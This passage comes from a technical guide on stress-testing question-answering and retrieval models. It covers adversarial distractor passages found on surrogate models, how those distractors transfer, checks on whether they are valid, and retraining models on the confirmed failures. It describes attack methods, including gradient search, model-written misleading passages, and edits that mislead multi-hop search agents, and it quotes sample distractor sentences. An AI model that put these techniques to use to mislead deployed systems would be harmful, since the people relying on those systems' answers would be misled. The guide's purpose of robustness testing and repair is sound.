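| AddAny on random-word surrogate, ordinary rule | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| AddAny on random-word surrogate, k-best rule | 3.6 | 52.2 |
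| AddOneSent | – | 56.5 |
| AddSent | – | 53.2 |
| AddSent and k-best on Wikipedia surrogate, combined | – | 31.9 |
| AddAny directly on the deployed model | – | 5.9 |

Success on the surrogate was a poor guide to success on the deployed model. The two rules damaged the Wikipedia surrogate almost equally, but its k-best distractors lowered the deployed model's score by 47.5 points and its ordinary ones by only 21.6. The random-word surrogate was the easiest to break, yet under either rule its distractors harmed the deployed model less than the Wikipedia surrogate's did. Of all the surrogate attacks, the one that left its surrogate with the highest score, 10.9, left the deployed model with the lowest. A tester who chose an attack by how much it damaged the surrogate would therefore have missed the most effective one.

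The stopping rule mattered more than the quality of the surrogate. Switching to k-best lowered the deployed model's score by 25.9 points with the Wikipedia surrogate and 23.9 with the random-word one. Replacing random words with Wikipedia passages lowered it by 8 to 10 points. Changing the rule also requires no extra queries to the deployed model before the final check.

AddSent did better than one might expect. It beat AddAny with the ordinary rule on either surrogate, and came within a point of k-best on the random-word surrogate. So a surrogate attack with a poor stopping rule can do worse than a set of fixed rules that needs no surrogate at all. (Without the human check, though, a few of AddSent's sentences may have contradicted the correct answer, which would flatter its result.)

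No surrogate attack came close to the 5.9 that AddAny reached by searching the deployed model directly. The deployed model and both surrogates were versions of BERT-base, which probably helped the attacks transfer, so attacks found on an unrelated surrogate might be less effective.

Nizar and Kobren also found that the deployed model failed on 606 questions with k-best distractors from the Wikipedia surrogate and on 538 with AddSent; 404 questions were in both groups. They describe these failures as answers with an F1 of 0, but that can't be right, because with 606 zeros the average F1 could be at most 39.4, and they report 42.4. The numbers fit if a failure is any answer that isn't an exact match.

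The deployed model had already missed 182 of the questions before any attack. Of the 818 it had answered exactly, k-best broke 424 and AddSent broke 356. Both attacks broke only 222 of the same questions, so together they broke 558. For repair, this overlap matters more than which attack is stronger. A training set built with k-best alone would have left out 134 questions that AddSent broke, and one built with AddSent alone would have left out 202 that k-best broke.

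Place names seem to have been a particular weakness. With k-best distractors, F1 fell from 89 to 19.2 on questions answered by a place, compared with a fall from 96.2 to 51.8 on questions answered by a person's name. Only about 40 of the 1,000 questions had places as answers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a tester could check it by collecting more such questions.

Nizar and Kobren found that adding the distractor at the beginning of the passage instead of the end barely changed overall scores. On individual passages, however, a distractor sometimes worked in one position but not the other. Trying both positions takes one extra query and might reveal failures that the first attempt missed.

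### Gradients and language models in place of word swapping

Newer attacks rarely test words one at a time as AddAny does. With white-box access to a surrogate, a program can use gradients to estimate how every possible word swap would affect the model's answer, then test only the most promising swaps. HotFlip was an early method of this kind, and the later GCG became widely used against large language models. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient search to systems that retrieve documents before answering. Its misleading passages worked at most 57% of the time on models that the search had not used.

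A language model can also learn to write the attack. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write misleading passages, using another small model as the surrogate. The passages misled a range of models, most of them much larger, 86% to 92% of the time.

Both of these attacks plant a false answer to the question, so the passages they produce are not distractors and don't belong in the training data for a repair.

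The tester can ask a capable language model to write valid distractors. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few examples and had it write passages that seem relevant to a question but don't answer it. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", such a passage might give the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son. Other passages described a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mentioned a wrong answer to deny it, or presented one as only a possibility.

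To measure how distracting a passage is, Amiraz and colleagues told a model to answer from that passage alone, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it didn't contain the answer. None of the passages did, so the right reply was always to decline. The passage's score is

distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE).

Computing this score requires the model's probabilities, so a tester would do it on a surrogate. It takes one query per passage, far fewer than a word-by-word search needs. Keeping only high-scoring passages follows the same logic as the k-best rule, since it selects those that mislead the surrogate by a wide margin.

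Amiraz and colleagues then put distracting passages next to the passage that contained the answer. Distracting passages scoring above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those scoring below 0.2 lowered it by about 0.5 to 5 points. These losses are much smaller than those AddAny caused, but nobody had tuned the passages word by word against a model, and they read like ordinary text that a deployed system might encounter.

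One example concerns the film that featured Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, was in the relevant passage. The distracting passage described the song's connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

That passage scored between 0.97 and 1 on the three smallest models, between 0.31 and 0.44 on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only 0.04 on the largest. Across all the passages, though, the seven models' scores gave largely the same ranking from most to least distracting. A small surrogate can therefore help a tester decide which passages to try first, but a high score on it doesn't mean that a larger deployed model will fail.

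A tester may be able to find distractors by searching instead of writing them. Amiraz and colleagues also searched Wikipedia for each question and took the highest-ranked passage that didn't contain the answer. When a second model refined the ranking, this produced the most distracting passage more often than any other single method, but another method did better for about 48% of questions. An owner could start by searching the company's own documents, then use a language model to write distractors the search doesn't supply, especially where only one document covers a topic.

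Every distractor written by a language model needs a validity check, because the model may give away the correct answer or contradict it. Amiraz and colleagues used another model to remove passages that stated or implied the correct answer, but this doesn't catch distractors that assert a false one. *Lost in the Noise* describes a check for both problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote distractors for several reasoning and alignment tests, then checked whether each one left the original question and its answer intact, and then whether it gave the answer away. Discarding distractors that failed either check removed 2.7% of the examples.

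The distractors that passed could still mislead the model that wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score on a test of logical reasoning fell from 70.2 to 35.2 when the prompt included one. Random documents lowered the score only to 66.3, so the extra length was probably not the main cause. But Gemini also checked the distractors, and it may have approved some for the same reason that they later misled it. Before using such examples for retraining, a tester should have people read a sample of them, as Jia and Liang did.

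## Confirming which failures the deployed model shares

The search produces a list of altered passages that break the surrogate. Some won't break the deployed model. Others will only seem to, because the alteration changed the correct answer or because the model also gets the question wrong with the original passage. Sorting them takes few queries, but any mistake ends up in the training data.

### The order of checks

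1. Ask the deployed model the question with the unaltered passage. If it answers wrongly, set the question aside, because the distractor can't be responsible for the error.
2. Ask again with the altered passage.
3. If the model's answers vary from run to run, repeat both versions several times.
4. Have a person check that the original answer is still correct for the altered passage.
5. Sort the cases. A shared failure is a valid passage that breaks both models. A surrogate-only failure is a valid passage that the deployed model still answers correctly. An invalid case is one where the alteration changed the correct answer or made it unclear.

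A BERT model gives the same answer every time, so one run is enough to confirm a failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If such a model gets a typical question wrong in 2% of runs, a thousand altered passages will produce about 20 failures by chance. If the distractors cause another 100, one in six of the observed failures is due to chance. Running each failed passage twice more and keeping only those that fail both times removes almost all the chance failures, since a model with a 2% error rate fails twice in a row only once in 2,500 tries.

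The unaltered passage needs repeated runs too, because errors cluster on hard questions. If the model gets a question right only half the time, it has a one in four chance of answering correctly on the unaltered passage and incorrectly on the one with the distractor, even if the distractor has no effect.

Scoring has to allow for the extra words in a language model's reply. Amiraz and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer, so "George Washington" is correct when the reference is "Washington". This rule also accepts a reply that mentions the reference answer but then chooses another, so a person should read some of the accepted replies.

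### Shared weaknesses and quirks of one model

Jia and Liang made distractors for each of four models and then tried them on the other three. The four were single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, which have different network designs. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The table gives each model's F1.

| Distractors | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble |
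|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent, made for no model | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent, made for Match-LSTM single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent, made for Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent, made for BiDAF single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent, made for BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny, made for Match-LSTM single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
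| AddAny, made for Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny, made for BiDAF single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny, made for BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddSent's distractors transferred well between models. Those made for the single BiDAF model lowered the single Match-LSTM model's score by 38.7 points, which is 88% of the drop caused by distractors made for Match-LSTM itself. AddAny's word sequences mostly didn't transfer. The sequences that cut the single BiDAF model's score to 4.8 left the two Match-LSTM models with scores of 58.4 and 60.5. They lowered the single Match-LSTM model's score only 20% as much as sequences made for it.

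AddSent attacks probably transfer better than AddAny attacks because they exploit over-stability, a weakness both model designs share. AddAny chooses its words to fit one model's probabilities, so those words may work only because of accidents in that model's training.

The 88% overstates how much the surrogate helps, though. AddSent chooses from the same few sentences whichever model it is attacking, and a sentence picked at random already lowers the single Match-LSTM model's score to 39.0. Using BiDAF to choose the sentence lowers it to 32.7, and using Match-LSTM itself lowers it to 27.3. By this measure, the surrogate gives about half the benefit of searching the target directly.

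Some evidence suggests that small, older models share weaknesses with large language models. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) found that the errors BERT-type models make on naturally altered SQuAD text carry over significantly to large language models. But the overlap depends heavily on the attack. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested misleading passages on a search model, a model that reorders search results, and GPT-4o acting as a judge of relevance. Inserting the search query or its keywords into a passage often fooled both smaller models but rarely GPT-4o. With inserted sentences, some passages fooled one model, some two, and some all three.

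### How many failures survive

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied most of these checks to a set of failures. Their method, CatAttack, is close to the procedure described here, but it adds irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems instead of testing reading comprehension. They used DeepSeek V3 as the surrogate for DeepSeek R1, a slower and more expensive reasoning model from the same family. GPT-4o wrote the alterations, with up to 20 attempts per problem.

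| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Problems sampled | 2,000 |
| V3 solves the unaltered problem | 1,618 |
| An altered version breaks V3 | 574 |
| The altered version also seems to break R1 | about 114 |
| The altered problem still means the same | about 68 |
| R1's answer really is wrong | about 55 |

The last two rows follow from the proportions that Rajeev and colleagues report, 60% and then about 80%. Roughly one in ten of the surrogate's failures was therefore usable. Human reviewers ruled out more than half of R1's apparent failures. The count of 55 may still be slightly high, because the procedure they describe does not include running R1 on the unaltered problems at this stage.

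One real failure involved finding the missing side of a triangle. R1 correctly answered 61 on the original problem. When "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" was added to the end, R1 took seven times as long and answered 175.

Rajeev and colleagues then added three sentences that could follow any problem to another 225 problems, running each version six times. R1's ordinary error rate was 1.5%. The hint about 175 doubled this rate and a sentence about saving money multiplied it by 1.7, but "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" left it unchanged.

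They also report that the three sentences together tripled the error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a problem counts as broken if any one of the sentences broke it. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, three independent runs without a distractor would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since errors cluster on hard problems. A tester who tries several distractors on each question should give the unaltered question the same number of tries.

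Transfer rates were higher in an experiment closer to reading comprehension. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer a question through a chain of searches. One question asked which drug reverses the active ingredient of the blood thinner Pradaxa. The correct answer is idarucizumab. The researchers edited a document to make warfarin, a different blood thinner, more prominent, without adding anything false. The system then answered "vitamin K", which reverses warfarin.

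Edits made against GPT-5.1 succeeded on 120 of 144 questions, or 83.3%. The same edited documents misled four other models, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, between 48.2% and 68.3% of the time. In all these figures, an edit counts as a success if the system's next search goes to the wrong subject. Only 91 of the 144 questions ended in a wrong final answer on GPT-5.1, so the other models probably also gave wrong final answers less often than these figures suggest.

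The software around the model also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 but changed how it organized its searches, the success rate fell from 83.3% to about 60%, no higher than on some other companies' models. Where possible, testers should therefore run the surrogate with the same instructions, document format and search steps as the deployed model.

### Checking that the correct answer still stands

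Invalid cases can be common among failures even when they are rare among distractors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 altered passages have a new correct answer. A model that reads them well will give the new answer, and the old answer key will mark all 50 as failures. If the model also fails 10% of the valid passages, that adds 95 real failures, and about a third of the total is invalid. This share rises as the deployed model improves, because a better model makes fewer real errors. A random sample of distractors would show only about 5% invalid, so people should read the confirmed failures instead, and all of them if there are only a few hundred.

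CatAttack shows that instructions to the attacking model are not enough to preserve a problem's meaning. GPT-4o was told not to change the original problem's words and to criticize its own revisions if they did, but 40% of the altered problems that seemed to make R1 fail no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

Validity depends on the question as well as the distractor. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, pays $1,500 a month in expenses and recovers the $25,000 in ten months, so the monthly revenue must be $4,000. Rajeev and colleagues added "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments", and V3 answered $4,625. That is the right answer if Kim has to set aside 20% of the monthly profit first, since $2,500 / 0.8 + $1,500 = $4,625. V3 apparently took the advice as a condition of the problem, and some people might too. After a calculus problem,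 the same sentence is plainly irrelevant. A tester should leave out doubtful cases like Kim's store, because training on them would teach the model to ignore relevant text.

Software can help decide which cases people should read first. Amiraz and colleagues used an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to remove passages that implied the correct answer. A tester can use the same tool to check whether the distractor supports the deployed model's wrong answer. If it does, the distractor may contradict the original passage, and a person should review the case. An entailment model may make mistakes when the texts share words, so a distractor that passes this check could still support the wrong answer.

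Such filters can also be too strict. Zhou and colleagues used one to check whether each inserted sentence was true. At a threshold of 0.70, the edited documents preserved 97% of the facts and the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.90 preserved all the facts, but the filter rejected most insertions and the success rate fell to 61.1%. For repair, it seems better to use a loose filter and let people make the final decision.

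### Counting shared failures

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. CatAttack's 114 apparent failures are 20% of the 574 problems that broke the surrogate but only 7% of the 1,618 problems attacked. Zhou and colleagues divide by every question that a model answers correctly with unedited documents, including those where the edits failed to mislead GPT-5.1, so their 48.2% is not comparable to CatAttack's 20%. A tester can usefully report both the share of surrogate failures that carry over, which shows how good the surrogate is, and the share of all answerable questions that the deployed model gets wrong under attack, which shows how vulnerable it is.

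Skipping the unaltered question can inflate either rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count every wrong answer on an altered image as a successful attack. One adversarially trained classifier in their comparison shows a success rate close to 40% under most of the attacks, both weak and strong. Most of those successes are probably images the classifier misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

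The same problem affects the 606 failures that Nizar and Kobren report for k-best distractors. Leaving out the 182 questions that the deployed model had already missed lowers the failure rate from 61% to 52%. For AddSent, the same correction lowers it from 54% to 44%.

These failures are answers that did not match exactly, so they can include near misses. Before the attack, the deployed model's published average F1 was 89.9. The 818 exact answers contributed 81.8 of those points, leaving 8.1 for the other 182 questions, an average F1 of about 45. Many of those 182 answers were probably right apart from a missing or extra word. With k-best distractors, the average F1 was 42.4, of which the 394 exact answers contributed 39.4. The remaining 3.0 points were spread over 606 failures, an average F1 of only about 5, so most of those answers must have been completely wrong.

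Nizar and Kobren also give a third definition of success, which counts any drop in F1. That would include a reply of "Bogusławski Theatre" in place of the theater's full name. For repair, a stricter rule makes more sense. A tester could count a failure only if F1 fell from at least 80 to 0 under the attack, and have a person read the cases in between.

### Which failures to repair first

Nizar and Kobren break down the damage from k-best distractors by type of answer. Multiplying each type's loss by its share of the questions gives its approximate contribution to the overall loss, shown in the last column. (The published shares add up to 102%, so the contributions are slightly too high.)

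| Answer type | Share of questions | F1 before | F1 after | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 48% | 88.0 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Others | 9.5% | 89.7 | 34.7 | 5.2 |
| Dates | 8.4% | 96.8 | 40.3 | 4.7 |
| Numbers | 11.4% | 92.1 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| Names | 7.4% | 96.2 | 51.8 | 3.3 |
| Places | 4.2% | 89.0 | 19.2 | 2.9 |
| Other entities | 7.2% | 90.9 | 58.7 | 2.3 |
| Verb phrases | 2.7% | 91.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 |
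| Clauses | 1.3% | 82.9 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Adjective phrases | 1.9% | 70.3 | 27.8 | 0.8 |

Only about 13 questions have a clause as the answer, too few to show that clauses are the worst weakness they appear to be. Each is worth 7.7 points of the clause score, so the score of 7.6 is about what a model would get for answering one question correctly and failing the rest. Ordinary noun phrases lost fewer points per question but account for nearly half of the total loss. Repairing clauses alone would recover about one point of the overall score at most.

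The best order for a company depends on what its users ask and how serious an error would be. Dates make up 8.4% of these questions but might be most of what people ask about a contract, where a wrong date could be expensive. A company can replace the second column with figures from its own logs and recalculate the last column. Rare question types need more test questions before anyone draws conclusions about them.

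Another way to group failures is by the detail the model overlooked, as Jia and Liang did for 100 AddSent distractors that had fooled BiDAF. In 75 cases the distractor had a different name from the question, in 33 a word of opposite meaning, and in 17 a different number or date. Some had more than one change. This grouping is a better guide to what to put in the training data than answer types are. If most failures involve swapped names, the model needs training on passages where only the name separates the right sentence from the wrong one.

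### What predicts transfer

Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on other models, and the image benchmark shows this even more clearly than the k-best results did. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an attack that altered each image in many small steps overfitted to the surrogate, fooling it 99.6% of the time but averaging only 27.7% across all the models and defenses. An attack that made a single large step fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time but averaged 30.3%.

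Attacking several models at once seems to reduce this problem. In Jia and Liang's table, AddAny sequences made for an ensemble always lowered the other design's F1 by 6 to 10 points more than sequences made for a single model. A sequence that works on several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. A tester who has trained two or three surrogates with different random seeds could average their probabilities during the search.

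Similar models also tend to share failures. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found strong transfer between small and large versions of the same image classifier. Their main result was that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones, to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. In tests on 2,000 images, attacks made on ordinary surrogates left ordinary targets with 32.9% accuracy and adversarially trained targets with 48.1%. Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates left them with 26.6% and 13.2%, respectively.

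Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. When classifying a picture of an ostrich, an ordinary model relied on feather texture and patches of background, whereas the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Other models are more likely to use those larger features too, so an attack that disrupts them is more likely to transfer.

For reading comprehension, this suggests retraining the surrogate on its own distractors and then searching it for new ones. If retraining removes the surrogate's accidental weaknesses, other models may be more likely to share those that remain. The image result doesn't guarantee this, because a text model may instead learn a narrow trick for spotting the distractors. The result is also a reason to be careful after a repair, since attacks found on an ordinary surrogate may expose few failures in a retrained model, even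 when attacks found on a retrained surrogate would break it.

If all the surrogates resemble the deployed model, they may all find the same failures. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing with both similar and dissimilar surrogates to find a wider range of failures, but they give no experiments to show that this works. Their similarity measure also compares the models' internal activity, which requires access to the deployed model's internals. A tester with black-box access could instead measure similarity by how often a surrogate and the deployed model give the same wrong answer.

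### Failures that only the surrogate has

A tester shouldn't count attacks that fool only the surrogate as evidence of a weakness in the deployed model, but they are still worth storing. They can help correct the surrogate, and they make good test questions after the repair, because the deployed model already answers them correctly and should continue to. Some may also have nearly fooled the deployed model, and could succeed if placed at the other end of the passage or tried in a later run.

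It is less clear whether to train on attacks that fool the surrogate but not the deployed model. Training on them can't correct an error the deployed model doesn't make, and each one takes up space in the training data. A modest number might help the repair extend to distractors that the search didn't find, but none of the transfer experiments above tested this.

The procedure also misses failures that only the deployed model has. Rajeev and colleagues tested R1 on the 574 problems where attacks had succeeded against V3 and left out the other 1,044, some of which might have made R1 fail. A tester can estimate how common such missed failures are by sending the deployed model a random sample of, say, 100 altered passages that the surrogate answered correctly. If the deployed model fails on 15 of them, the surrogate is missing many failures, and the tester should try a different surrogate or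 a direct search.

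## Retraining on the failures, and what to do without access to the weights

The next step is to retrain the deployed model on the confirmed failures. Nizar and Kobren stopped before this step, and most retraining experiments used AddSent's distractors instead of ones found on a surrogate.

### Building the training set

The tester should split the passages into a training part and a test part before making any attacks, and keep all the questions about one passage in the same part. Otherwise the retrained model could pass the test by remembering passages. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) built its repair data by running AddSent on SQuAD's training questions, and tested on the development questions.

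Each altered passage needs the correct answer as its label. Retraining the deployed model on its own answers, which served as the surrogate's training labels, would reinforce its mistakes. SQuAD-style data also record where in the passage the answer starts, so the tester has to recalculate that position after inserting a distractor before the answer.

Near-duplicates are common because AddSent produces up to five distractors for one question, and several searches on the same passage can produce similar wording. Five versions of one passage give it five times the weight in training. Keeping one or two distractors per question is probably enough.

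The tester should also leave at least one whole type of attack out of the training data. If the training set contains only k-best distractors, for example, AddSent can test whether the repair extends to another kind. *Sieve and Sage* does this with a filter for misleading passages. The filter was trained only on passages that gave a wrong name as the answer, and the test added passages that denied the correct answer or described a different subject.

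Finally, the set needs passages in which the last sentence, or a sentence that closely resembles the question, contains the answer. Without them, a model can reduce its errors by ignoring such sentences altogether. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, saw a similar effect when they switched off the parts of four language models that seemed responsible for distraction. Accuracy on medical questions with a distractor rose from 40.8% to 58.8%, but when the added sentence pointed to the correct answer, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 32.9%. The repair made the models avoid whatever answer the added sentence suggested, without making them better at judging relevance.

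### How much adversarial data to use

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. A repair combines two losses:

total loss = (1 − m) × ordinary loss + m × adversarial loss,

where m is between 0 and 1. The usual way to set m is to choose what share of the training examples are adversarial.

If m, the adversarial share of the training set, is too small, the model hardly changes. Adding 300 confirmed failures to SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, for example, makes m only 0.3%. Raising it to 20% would take about 21,900 adversarial examples, or 73 repetitions of each failure, which the model might memorize. It would be better to use the surrogate to find distractors for many more training passages. If m is too large, the model trains too little on ordinary passages and may learn to answer as if every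 passage contained a distractor.

Wang and Bansal set m at 20%. Their model had an F1 of 84.7 on ordinary questions and 42.5 on AddSent's distractors. Retraining on AddSent examples raised the second figure to 79.6. The recovered share, meaning the part of the lost F1 that retraining wins back, was

(79.6 − 42.5) / (84.7 − 42.5) = 88%.

Ordinary F1 fell by less than a point, to 83.8. With AddSentDiverse, their more varied version of the attack, it fell to 83.5.

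*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) compares several values of m on ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Adversarial share | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 78.2 |
| 10% | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| 20% | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| 30% | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| 40% | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 45.6 | 44.9 |

They conclude that a 20% share of adversarial examples is best and that a small model can't handle more. But the first 10% lowered the score on ordinary questions by almost 15 points and the next 10% by less than one, so the adversarial share alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. They had only 1,779 adversarial examples. If they used all of them in every mix, the 50% mix contained only about 1,800 ordinary questions, compared with about 16,000 in the 10% mix, and the collapse may come from that shortage.

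Another experiment supports this reading. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) kept all the ordinary training data for a multiple-choice reading test and added attacked copies, using each of four attacks on a quarter of the data. That doubled the training set, so m was 50%, yet the model improved on all four attacks and lost only a little on ordinary questions. But in tests on text classifiers, *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) found that a higher ratio of adversarial examples didn't necessarily make the models more robust.

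Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also retrained a larger model, ELECTRA-base, at 20%. Exact match rose from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and, surprisingly, from 85.5 to 90.0 on ordinary SQuAD. These results need caution because the model may have trained on its own test questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report training on 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set they tested on. They also don't explain how they separated the AddSent examples.

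A sensible starting point is 20%, with runs at 10% and 40% that keep the number of ordinary examples fixed. The owner also needs a control, such as the second model Jia and Liang trained on the original data alone, to separate the effect of the distractors from the effect of retraining.

### A fixed set or repeated rounds

The owner can attack the original model once and retrain on that fixed set of results, or repeat the process in rounds. In each later round, they attack the retrained model, add the new failures to the old ones, and retrain again.

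A fixed set takes less work, and people can check every example in it. But its attacks target the original model, which training changes within a few hours. The retrained model may handle those distractors correctly and still fail on others. Repeated rounds can find the others, but each round needs new validity checks, and the owner has to keep the earlier failures in the training data so that the model doesn't start failing on them again. A tester with black-box access also needs a new surrogate each round, because the old one copies the old model's mistakes. At 87,599 queries per surrogate, five rounds would take about 438,000 queries, not counting any used for confirmation.

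Repeated retraining only helps if the attacks target the model's weakness. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) used gradients to generate attacks during training. This improved ordinary reading scores, but the paper concludes that it is not a defense against AddSent. This makes sense, because gradient-based training corrects over-sensitivity, while AddSent's distractors exploit the opposite fault, over-stability.

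### Attacks on other models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found with image classifiers that attacking a model during its own training can fail in a less obvious way. They studied a fast attack that calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction it indicates. A model can reduce its loss on such images by becoming robust, but it can also do so by merely weakening the attack, changing its gradients until they no longer point toward damaging changes.

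They observed the second outcome. Retraining reduced one classifier's error rate under this attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, but its error rate was 36.3% when they made the altered images on a different classifier. Adding a small random step before calculating the gradient raised it to 64.8%.

Their solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attacks from other models whose weights stay fixed. Half the images in each batch are adversarial, made using either the model in training or one of the fixed models, chosen at random. Training can't weaken an attack made on a fixed model, so the model in training can reduce its loss on that attack only by learning to resist it. Tramèr and colleagues then tested the trained models with attacks from three other models that were not used in training. The table gives error rates in percent.

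| Training | Ordinary images | Fast attack on the model itself | Worst attack from the further models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Attacks on itself only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Itself and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Itself and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Adding a third fixed model barely helped. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model being trained, and that using a variety of models adds little. The method left the classifiers vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks.

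For reading comprehension, this is a reason to use surrogate attacks even when the owner could attack the deployed model directly. A reading model might learn to give such extreme probabilities that no single word swap affects expected F1. AddAny would then find nothing to improve, and the model would look robust. Distractors found on a fixed surrogate would avoid this problem. But the evidence is from images, and those distractors don't get harder for the deployed model as it improves. Mixing attacks from both sources, as Tramèr and colleagues did, seems safer.

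### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A few hundred examples can be enough for a partial repair. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned trained models on up to 1,000 examples of an attack, stopping when the score on ordinary development questions had not improved for five passes through the data. Fine-tuning on 400 distractor examples from adversarial SQuAD recovered more than 60% of the performance BiDAF had lost, but lowered its performance on ordinary SQuAD by about 7%. QANet showed the same trend.

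Liu and colleagues distinguish three results of retraining a model on its failures. If the model recovers and keeps its ordinary score, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If it doesn't recover, the weakness may lie in the model. If its ordinary score falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones, often because the new ones contain a shortcut. Retraining on Adversarial SQuAD gave the third result, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned to ignore the last sentence, where the distractor always appeared.

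Another of their tests shows that a fast recovery can be misleading. The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another when both contained numbers. One model recovered completely after retraining on 100 examples, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic. But the examples followed simple patterns. When the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the correct label was "neutral" 95% of the time, and three such rules were enough to label 82% of the examples correctly.

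A quick recovery therefore shows that the model can learn to give the right answers on this attack, and that doing so is cheap. It doesn't show what the model learned. (Liu and colleagues also reported the learning rate that gave the best score on the attack, so their recoveries are slightly flattering.)

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tried to choose better examples for retraining. They trained ELECTRA-small on adversarial SQuAD for five passes and recorded its F1 on each example after every pass. They treated the examples whose F1 varied most as "ambiguous". They then fine-tuned the original model on the 500 most ambiguous examples and compared the result with fine-tuning on 700 random examples and on 700 that all contained a distractor. To check for the last-sentence shortcut, they also shuffled the sentences in each passage.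 The table gives F1, including on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples gave the largest gain on adversarial SQuAD, with a recovered share of 81% compared with 67% for random ones. Shuffling the sentences removed around half of the gain in every case, so position seems to explain much of the improvement, but not all. Chen and Tanrikulu's own figures show that their method harmed ordinary performance more than random selection did on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, although they write that it does less harm.

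A more serious problem with the comparison is that the models may have been tested on examples they were trained on. The adversarial set has only 1,787 examples, and the paper doesn't describe setting any aside for testing. The best model answered about 237 more of them correctly than the original did, and all of these could be among the 500 it had trained on. Choosing ambiguous examples would benefit most from such an overlap, because training changes the model's answers to them most easily. It is still a reasonable idea when the training budget is small, but it needs a test on unseen passages.

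### Using a provider's fine-tuning service

A customer of a fine-tuning service can usually upload examples but not change the loss, so the share of adversarial examples in the file determines m. The upper end of Google Cloud's suggested minimum is 500 examples, and 20% of a file that size would be 100 confirmed failures.

The closest evidence comes from two open-weight Llama models that Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned on 800 questions, each with five passages. One version trained on the passages a search engine ranked highest, and another on the most distracting passages they could find or write. Averaged over four sets of test questions, the percentage of correct answers was:

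| Training passages | 3B, answer in passages | 3B, answer missing | 8B, answer in passages | 8B, answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60 | 21 | 65 | 20 |
| Top search results | 64 | 20 | 71 | 31 |
| Most distracting | 65 | 31 | 69 | 40 |

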